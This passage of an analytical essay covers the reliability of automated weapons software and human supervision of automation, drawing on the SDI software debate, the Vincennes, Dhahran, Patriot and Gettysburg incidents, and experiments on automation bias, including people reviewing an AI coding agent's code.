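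He argued first that software that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets. Programmers use these assumptions to decide how the program recognises an object, how often it samples the sensors and which signals it discards as noise. In a missile attack, the enemy chooses the targets and decoys and can change them on the day of battle. The attack would also destroy or jam some of the defence's own sensors, computers and communication links, and nobody could predict which.

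Engineers usually plan for damage by designing software that loses some functions but keeps running. Parnas had seen this succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions held for missile defence.

Nobody could test the missile defence system realistically. The armed forces tested even small changes to an aircraft's software extensively on the ground and then in flights that closely approximated battle, yet mistakes still appeared in combat.

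Nobody could repair the program during the battle either, because a missile attack would be over too quickly. It would also leave little possibility of human intervention. Parnas thought software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter to make them, and in Vietnam people had written debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

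These gaps matter more for software than for a bridge or an engine. Engineers describe most physical structures with continuous functions, so a small change in the load causes a small change in the result. A beam that carries 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will carry 11. A program moves among discrete states, and a tiny change in its input can send it down a different path. If its programmers reserved space for 4,096 tracks, it may run perfectly with 4,096 and fail at 4,097, with no earlier sign of strain to warn an operator who has watched it succeed thousands of times.

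Testing every path through a large program is impossible. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, they can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take nearly 35 years. Computer hardware also has an enormous number of states, but Parnas pointed out that, unlike software, it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely.

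His own work also made him doubt that better programming methods could rescue the project. Since 1977 he had been helping to rebuild a Navy program by the best academic principles. He had expected this to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. According to Borning, an official study had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million lines, at least 12 times the length of SAGE's program. A proof also would not help if the specification was wrong. Borning gave the example of the radar at Thule in 1960, whose designers had not thought about the moon.

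Parnas also doubted that artificial intelligence would help. Programmers of the day often built it by asking human experts for their rules of thumb. He asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in space. If nobody could, programmers had no expert to copy. The same problem limits human supervision, because an officer watching the midcourse battle could not tell which objects were warheads any better than the program could.

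Parnas ended his main essay by predicting that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This claim is weaker than predicting that the system would fail, and easier to defend. A program that nobody could test might happen to work, but a government could not safely give up its nuclear deterrent on that chance.

### The replies

One reply was that Parnas had presented a practical difficulty as an impossibility. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law. He said that nobody knew how to verify such programs, that 20 more years of research would not change this, and that nobody could write a specification worth proving things about when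 the enemy controlled half the facts.

The most substantial reply came from the panel he had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group. It agreed that software was SDI's most important problem and criticised designs that required tight central coordination. It recommended many battle stations that could fight more or less independently. Engineers could then test one station thoroughly and infer the whole system's behaviour from tests of a few, and a fault in one station would not stop the others.

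How much this helps depends on whether the stations fail independently. Suppose there are 100, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in battle. If they fail independently, about 90 will work, and the chance that fewer than 80 will is less than one in 1,000. But if they all run the same program, and the 10 per cent is the chance that an unexpected decoy defeats it, they will all work or all fail together. The average number of working stations is still 90, but there is a 10 per cent chance of having no defence at all. SAGE's spare computers were also vulnerable to failing together.

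Borning had two other objections to the decentralised design. First, a station that fought alone would have to do everything the whole system did, so its program would not be much simpler. Second, the stations would still affect one another. They would need to exchange data to track objects accurately and pick out warheads, and when one station destroyed a warhead, the debris and radiation could confuse another's sensors. Only a realistic battle would show how these effects combined. The group's design was probably better than the centralised ones, since it removed some ways for the whole system to fail at once, but it did not make the system testable.

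Supporters also said that a defence need not be perfect. The Office of Technology Assessment described SDI's plan for a first phase that would make Soviet planners less confident about the outcome of an attack. By its estimate, the kind of system planned for the late 1990s might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. Creating doubt among Soviet planners is a much easier standard to meet than Reagan's, which was the one Parnas had addressed. His argument even gives the lower standard some support, because if Americans could not know whether the software would work, Soviet planners could not count on its failing.

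But the kind of imperfection matters. A defence that always stops half the warheads has the same average as one that stops all of them half the time. In an attack by 1,000 warheads, however, the first lets 500 through, while the second lets through either none or all 1,000. Software faults tend to produce this all-or-nothing result. Either defence might deter an attack if the United States kept its own missiles, but neither would justify giving them up. Soviet planners could also restore their confidence by building more missiles, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the first phase would soon need additions to keep its value.

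The system could still fire when nobody was attacking. Supporters had a stronger case on this point than advocates of launch on warning, because an interceptor that fires at nothing kills no one. Borning accepted that an accidental activation was in itself less serious than an accidental missile launch. If a mistaken activation does little harm, a president does not need to approve each one. Suppose that firing by mistake is one thousandth as bad as failing to fire at a real attack. The system should then fire whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1 per cent. A single alarm from the fairly good sensor described earlier is enough, because it means a 1 per cent chance of attack.

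Borning worried about the consequences of activating the defence. Some proposed weapons used nuclear explosions to power lasers, and others would have been launched from submarines on rockets that could look like attacking missiles. If the defence was connected to the rest of the nuclear forces, activating it could also set off alerts on both sides. If a mistaken activation in a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, it is at least 2 per cent as bad as failing to fire at a real attack. The probability of attack needed to justify firing then rises to about 2 per cent, and the same single alarm is no longer enough.

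The interceptors might also hit a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, which looks much like a missile during boost. In 1980 a routine Soviet training launch prompted a conference of senior American officers. The claim that mistakes do little harm is therefore most convincing for non-nuclear interceptors in peacetime, with a separate command system for the offensive missiles, and least convincing in the crises for which Abrahamson wanted to reserve automatic control.

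### The 1988 assessment and the problem of knowing

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to judge whether SDI's software was feasible. The office's advisory panel included both Parnas and executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, but members did not have to endorse the report. The report concluded that there was a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically in the system's first, and presumably only, real war. It attributed this risk to the difficulty of realistic testing, as Licklider had done 19 years earlier.

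Newspapers made the finding stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* changed a "significant probability" of failure to a system that "likely would" fail. A one-in-five chance of failure would be significant but not likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a rebuttal from a conservative research institute, kept the original wording but disputed the claim that nobody could build a working system. Neither side could measure the failure rate because the system did not exist. The United States never built it, but returned to the idea of interceptors in orbit in 2025 with the Golden Dome programme.

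Both sides mostly argued about whether the software would work. Wiener's objection is about whether anyone would know in time if it didn't. Frequent failures could do little damage if operators always noticed them and had something else to fall back on, but even one failure in 1,000 battles could be disastrous if nobody could recognise it.

Officers needed several minutes to dismiss the simulated attack of November 1979, even with separate displays to compare. An automatic defence with 57 seconds to fire would have released its interceptors before they finished checking. More reliable software would make such mistaken activations rarer but would not give officers more time to catch them.

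In a real attack, the defence could fail without appearing to. Parnas listed evaluating each attempt to destroy a target among the software's tasks, so the program that aimed the weapons would also have reported whether they had hit. If it misclassified decoys as warheads, it could destroy the decoys and report a successful defence, and a second screen fed by the same computers would not expose the mistake.

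Ground radars could contradict a false report of success, provided that they sent their data through separate computers. They would detect the surviving warheads about 15 minutes before impact, far too late to attack the missiles again during boost, but early enough for the terminal defences to prepare and for a president to learn that the shield had failed. None of the replies to Parnas addressed the need for this outside evidence. Independent battle stations might limit the damage from a fault, but if they all used the same method to assess their hits, they would all report the same false success.

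## Air-defence crews and mistaken engagements, 1988–2026

Unlike the missile shield that Parnas and his critics argued about, smaller air-defence systems have been used in combat, and investigators have sometimes been able to compare a computer's records with what its crew believed. The best-documented mistakes involve the American systems Patriot, which is land-based, and Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles.

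### What Aegis and Patriot leave to the crew

A Patriot crew sets the modes for identification and firing separately, so an operator approving a shot in semi-automatic mode may be relying on a label that the software assigned by itself.

An Aegis crew makes many of its choices beforehand by entering rules that the Navy calls doctrine. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one rule labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots within certain ranges and heights. Similar rules can control the weapons. In the most automatic setting, auto-special, Aegis fires at any track that meets the crew's conditions unless somebody intervenes.

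| Setting | What the machine does | What the operator sees and can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Labels and ranks tracks, then waits | Symbols in order of priority; nothing is launched until he approves |
| Patriot, automatic | Labels, ranks and fires | The same symbols; he has to override the engagement in time |
| Aegis, as Vincennes used it | Tracks aircraft and carries out each firing step on command | Height, speed, course and radio code of a selected track; several people must act before a launch |
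| Aegis, auto-special | Fires at tracks that meet the crew's rules | The same data; he has to stop the shot in time |
| A ship's close-in gun, automatic | Detects and shoots at fast objects near the ship | Very little, for lack of time; a "hold fire" setting keeps the gun from shooting |

These settings determine who gives the order to fire, not whether the order is right. The launch from USS Vincennes was a mistake, although people had to take every step that led to it and the computer's data about the target were correct.

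### A climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is unusually detailed because the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the flight second by second, along with many of the buttons that operators pressed.

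According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily inside its assigned air corridor and answered radio challenges with a civilian code. The captain, Will Rogers, believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship and gaining speed.

The first mistake was attributing a military transponder code to the airliner. An aircraft's transponder replies automatically to a ship's coded challenge. The ship's identification supervisor had a device that displayed replies from a distance he selected, but the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He apparently left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew roughly 10 kilometres towards the ship. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and the investigators thought he had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner, but he reported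 a possible F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large display.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The reports that reached Rogers were accurate until the aircraft was about 28 kilometres away. Officers then heard the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed them the air picture, call out a falling altitude, while Aegis recorded a climb through 12,000 feet. Medical experts suggested that he was so sure the aircraft was an F-14 that under stress he unconsciously made the evidence fit. The investigators also considered the simpler explanation that he may have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude.

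Several sailors later remembered seeing 7,800 feet on their screens. The aircraft did pass through that height, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The reports that the aircraft was descending came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds after he turned the firing key and flew for 21 seconds.

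Several people could have corrected Rogers. His chief air-defence adviser had the aircraft's true altitude on his console but did not look at it, and said afterwards that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, two sailors identified the track as a civilian flight and the captain judged it no threat to his ship, but the investigation's timeline lists no message passing this on to Vincennes.

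The launch needed at least three people: Rogers with his key, the anti-air warfare coordinator to order the missile, and a missile supervisor to authorise firing. The coordinator was new to the post and kept pressing the wrong buttons, so the supervisor pushed one request button more than 20 times before the system accepted the request. Nobody used the delay to check the target. Requiring three approvals adds little safety when all three people have heard the same wrong report.

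The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the altitude mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one fact would have been decisive. Local orders labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an attacker could have struck from 13,000 feet.

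Crist's view fits Rogers's conduct better. Rogers had permission to fire at 37 kilometres if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he held back because his sensors had not detected a fighter's radar, so he might have waited again if someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing.

The crew's belief also became the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving and outside its corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses who sincerely but wrongly reported a descent.

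Officials blamed the crew's errors rather than the equipment, but disciplined nobody. The equipment also made errors more likely, because the large displays could not show altitude and the identification device made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another. Crowe said that Aegis had worked as designed, yet recommended redesigning its displays, perhaps to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. American warships shot down no airliners in the next three decades, but they seldom fought under busy air routes, so their record is weak evidence that the changes worked.

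### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer handled time.

When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next. The radar then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If it found the object there, it confirmed that the object was a Scud and tracked it, but if the gate was in the wrong place, the radar found nothing.

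The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the crew had switched the system on, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, the digits of one tenth never end, as those of one third never end in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, which made each tick of the clock too short by a little under a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds.

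A Scud travels far in that time. According to GAO, the gate was off by 55 metres after 8 hours of operation and by 137 metres after 20, enough for Patriot to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours, and its gate was off by 687 metres.

The crew had no adequate sign of this. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, an online summary of a magazine article, says that the system did not display the Scud, even though the crew had received word of it. The summary is a weak source, and Orr's explanation, the Scud's speed, is not supported by GAO's later analysis. But if the radar was looking in the wrong place, one would expect no symbol to appear.

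Turning the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and fixed the problem by resetting the clock. The crew had about four days in which to do this, but they had no reason to.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. Since the error grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, enough for the system to lose track of a Scud. Army officials did not make this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

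The Israelis had found the fault by attaching external data recorders. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared causing a shutdown.

This repair is the best verified in these cases. GAO checked the corrected calculation over long run times, and the Army ran an endurance test to look for similar faults. Such checks are possible because faults in fixed rules recur, as Wiener noted.

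### Patriot's false missiles, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence systems reported missiles that did not exist. One battery shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Patriot crews in this war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and to protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but this limit protected friendly pilots only if the system identified their aircraft correctly. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so crews were permitted to fire on both.

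The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had received no friendly reply to their radio challenge. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

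The operators played a smaller part in the second case. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who later reconstructed the incident, the battery kept its launchers on standby as a precaution but left the system in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, a headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers, and the system then fired automatically, without a separate order to shoot.

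The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and identified three shortfalls. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

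Iraq did not launch heavy missile attacks, and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the Patriot batteries, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so 5 million times, and the system mistook one observation in a million for a missile, it would have reported five false missiles alongside nine real ones. A crew can work with such a system for months without seeing it fail and still have good reason to doubt its next alarm.

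The board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control. It also recommended repairing the identification equipment and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and it warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. SpaceNews reported that the board found Patriot had too much autonomy, which is fair but incomplete.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot in its early years and studied its crews for the Army after the shootdowns. He thought designers had automated one task after another and left the operator to supervise, without working out what a supervisor would need to know. The job was mostly boring, with occasional decisions that might have to be made in less than a minute. The Army trained crews with routine drills, which taught them to follow the console's prompts but gave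 them little practice in recognising when the prompts were wrong.

Judging by Hawley's account, the board's main remedy looks incomplete. An operator with more control but no better understanding will either approve whatever the system proposes or hesitate at random, and hesitation delays the response to a real missile attack. Years later Hawley was still dissatisfied with how the Army trained and assigned its crews. The board's summary proposes changes to software, displays and training, but sets no standard for judging whether crews have become better at catching the system's errors.

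People also made this kind of mistake without a largely automatic weapon. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot system had mistakenly tracked his aircraft first.

### The Gettysburg and the silent transponder, 2024

The Navy's identification equipment failed in another war two decades later. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier group had just come under attack by drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. A second missile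 passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The system that should have identified the jets as friendly was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The crew had reduced their radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

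A broken identification system is more dangerous if the crew thinks it works. Suppose an operator considers an object equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and a working system gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly jets and never from a missile. If the working system gets no reply, he can be about 98 per cent sure that the object is a missile. If the system is broken, the chance is still 50 per cent, but he cannot tell from the missing reply that the system is broken.

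People called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored the calls or did not hear them. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The second jet was only about a minute behind the first, so the crew had very little time to recognise the first mistake before repeating it. According to Business Insider, the crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

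The cruiser was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that night's strike on Yemen. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough.

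The investigators judged the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him. This is a stricter standard than the Navy applied in 1988, when investigators excused Rogers because he had reasonably trusted his team, even though there was correct data in the room. The Gettysburg's captain had faulty equipment and a team that could not help him, but he was held responsible partly because he could have known about both problems and dealt with them.

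The identification fault also affected other ships. Officials told The War Zone that since the shootdown the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. These figures measure effort, and better evidence of progress would be the number of friendly aircraft that crews misidentify in exercises when someone has secretly disabled the equipment.

### When the crew is too slow

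Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported in 1988 that Navy leaders had feared the airliner's destruction would discredit Aegis, but that the leaked findings blamed its operators instead. This is a reasonable argument for more automation, since Aegis had the correct altitude, speed and civilian code throughout, and tired, frightened people replaced them with less accurate information.

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not shoot back, their automatic close-in gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. The Vincennes investigators listed the Stark attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire, so the Navy's effort to prevent another such loss had contributed to a mistaken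 engagement.

The two disasters also suggest roughly how sure a captain should be of an attack before firing. If an attack would kill 37 people, an airliner carries 290, and a shot always destroys its target, firing does less expected harm than holding fire only when the chance of an attack is above about 89 per cent. If the attack would kill 290 sailors, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Rogers could not have known either number, and he had a duty to protect his crew. But a warning sent to captains after a disaster like the Stark's tends to lower the threshold without mentioning the other people who might be in the air.

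Patriot's record in 2003 supports automation in the conditions it was designed for. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. If crews had questioned every track, they might have saved the Tornado but let some of those missiles through.

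A fully automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared Flight 655. The rule for very fast aircraft would not have applied to an airliner at 380 knots, but people had also ordered that every track from Iran be treated as an assumed enemy at first. If they had turned that order into a rule to fire on any such aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 37 kilometres, Aegis would have applied it to accurate data and fired more than a minute before Rogers did.

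## Experiments on noticing when automation is wrong, 1983–2026

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators responsible for abnormal conditions. The better the machine, the less often operators have to step in, so they get little practice at a job that now consists only of the hard cases. Patriot crews were in roughly this position in 2003.

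Accidents show that supervisors sometimes miss a fault, but not how often. Experimenters can measure the miss rate because they plant the faults themselves.

### Supervising an AI programmer

In one of the most detailed recent experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people produced short programs with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits the code itself. Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made it fail the supplied checks in two others, and had a hidden error but still passed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

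Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had not, so their ratings gave almost no indication of whether the error remained.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument, because programming skill helped people fix errors and is the skill that automation allows to decline. In a preliminary interview, one regular user of AI said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

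A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure (39 and 40 per cent), so the result needs to be replicated.

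Many organisations depend on this kind of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

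Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on military users in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their answer. The cadets were compared with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

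When the AI's advice was wrong but the picture was clear enough to check, cadets followed the advice in about 8 per cent of trials and the public in about 18 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower, apparently because their totals include trials with correct advice.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't simply obey a computer, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. In practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier. The cadets changed their answers less often whatever the advice, in 14 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for the public,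 so part of their advantage may have been stubbornness.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice, but their trial counts make this doubtful. The 236 cadets did five easier trials each, and four-ninths of all trials came with AI advice, so about 524 of the easier trials should have included it. That is close to the 516 the researchers counted, so their total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received agreement and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

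The aircraft test comes from a much larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. As they expected, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. But the advice was right as often as it was wrong, so changing an answer was not in itself a mistake. The results therefore show how much people relied on the AI more than how well they judged it.

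People deferred to the machine far more often in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. The participant said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory study of 135 people and 67 per cent of the time in an online study of 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

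The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes. Its humanlike appearance made little difference, since people also reversed 65 per cent of their answers when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

The two results probably differ mainly because the cadets could compare a picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers counted errors differently. Holbrook's online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if these ratings had been accurate. Nobody told the participants during the task which answers were correct, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing.

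People's stated opinions of AI may not predict how they will act. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following the AI blindly. But these are self-reports, which may be inaccurate; Dissanayake's programmers also believed they had checked the code properly.

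### When the machine gives no alert

Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which a supervisor acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a supervisor does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The aircraft tests could measure only errors of commission, because participants always answered before they received any advice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports an experiment in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers were split into two groups. One group had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and the other had only the flight instruments. The students without the computer did better at monitoring, and Aviation Today reports that the aided students had a much lower response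 rate, presumably because they watched the computer instead of the instruments.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh helps to explain when this happens. Participants did other tasks while supervising an automatic system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. They could recognise a failure, but other work took their attention away from the system when they had no recent reason to watch it.

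The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in 1998 and found that some later remembered cues that had never appeared, much as sailors on USS Vincennes remembered an altitude that the airliner had not yet reached when they fired.

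Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, tested a simple aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. More automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a later paper by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, tested the hypothesis that people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when time is short. Horowitz and Kahn's results offer modest support for this hypothesis. Their participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change an answer after AI advice in the harder trials, but those trials hid more of the aircraft as well as allowing less time.

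### Sensitivity and threshold

A commander who learns that his crews miss faults in an automated system may tell them to be more sceptical of it. Signal detection theory can show how many more times that order would lead them to stop the system when it was working correctly.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 4 of the 10, but he also rejects 2 per cent of the 990 good ones, or about 20. Only 4 of his 24 rejections are correct. He misses 6 wrong recommendations and rejects 20 good ones, which makes 26 errors. If he had approved everything, there would have been only 10. His review is worthwhile only if approving a wrong recommendation does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

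The theory describes such a reviewer with two numbers, his sensitivity and his threshold. It assumes that each recommendation arouses a certain amount of suspicion in him. The suspicion scores of good recommendations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of wrong recommendations have the same spread but a higher average. His sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and it measures how well he can tell wrong recommendations from good ones. He rejects every recommendation that scores above his threshold.

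In a bell curve, 2 per cent of values lie more than 2.05 standard deviations above the average, so his threshold is 2.05. He catches 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so their average lies 0.25 below the threshold. His sensitivity is therefore 2.05 minus 0.25, or 1.80.

Telling him to be more sceptical lowers the threshold but leaves his sensitivity at 1.80, with the following results.

| Threshold | Faults caught, of 10 | Good recommendations rejected, of 990 | Share of rejections that are correct |
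|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.28 | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| 0.52 | 9 | 299 | 3% |

Catching 7 faults instead of 4 adds 80 false stops, which is worthwhile only if a missed fault is about 27 times as bad as a false stop. For the next two catches to be worthwhile, a missed fault must be about 100 times as bad. In a heavy missile attack, a crew that rejected 299 good recommendations would leave the defended site open to most of the missiles.

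The same arithmetic illustrates Bainbridge's irony. If engineers improve the machine until only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the original reviewer still rejects about 20 good ones in every 1,000 and catches only 40 per cent of the faulty ones, so about 2 per cent of his rejections are correct. He would soon learn that his suspicions are nearly always mistaken, and a reasonable person would then reject fewer recommendations.

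The theory also suggests checking whether false stops rose in any experiment that reports more catches. If they did, participants may only have become more suspicious of everything.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

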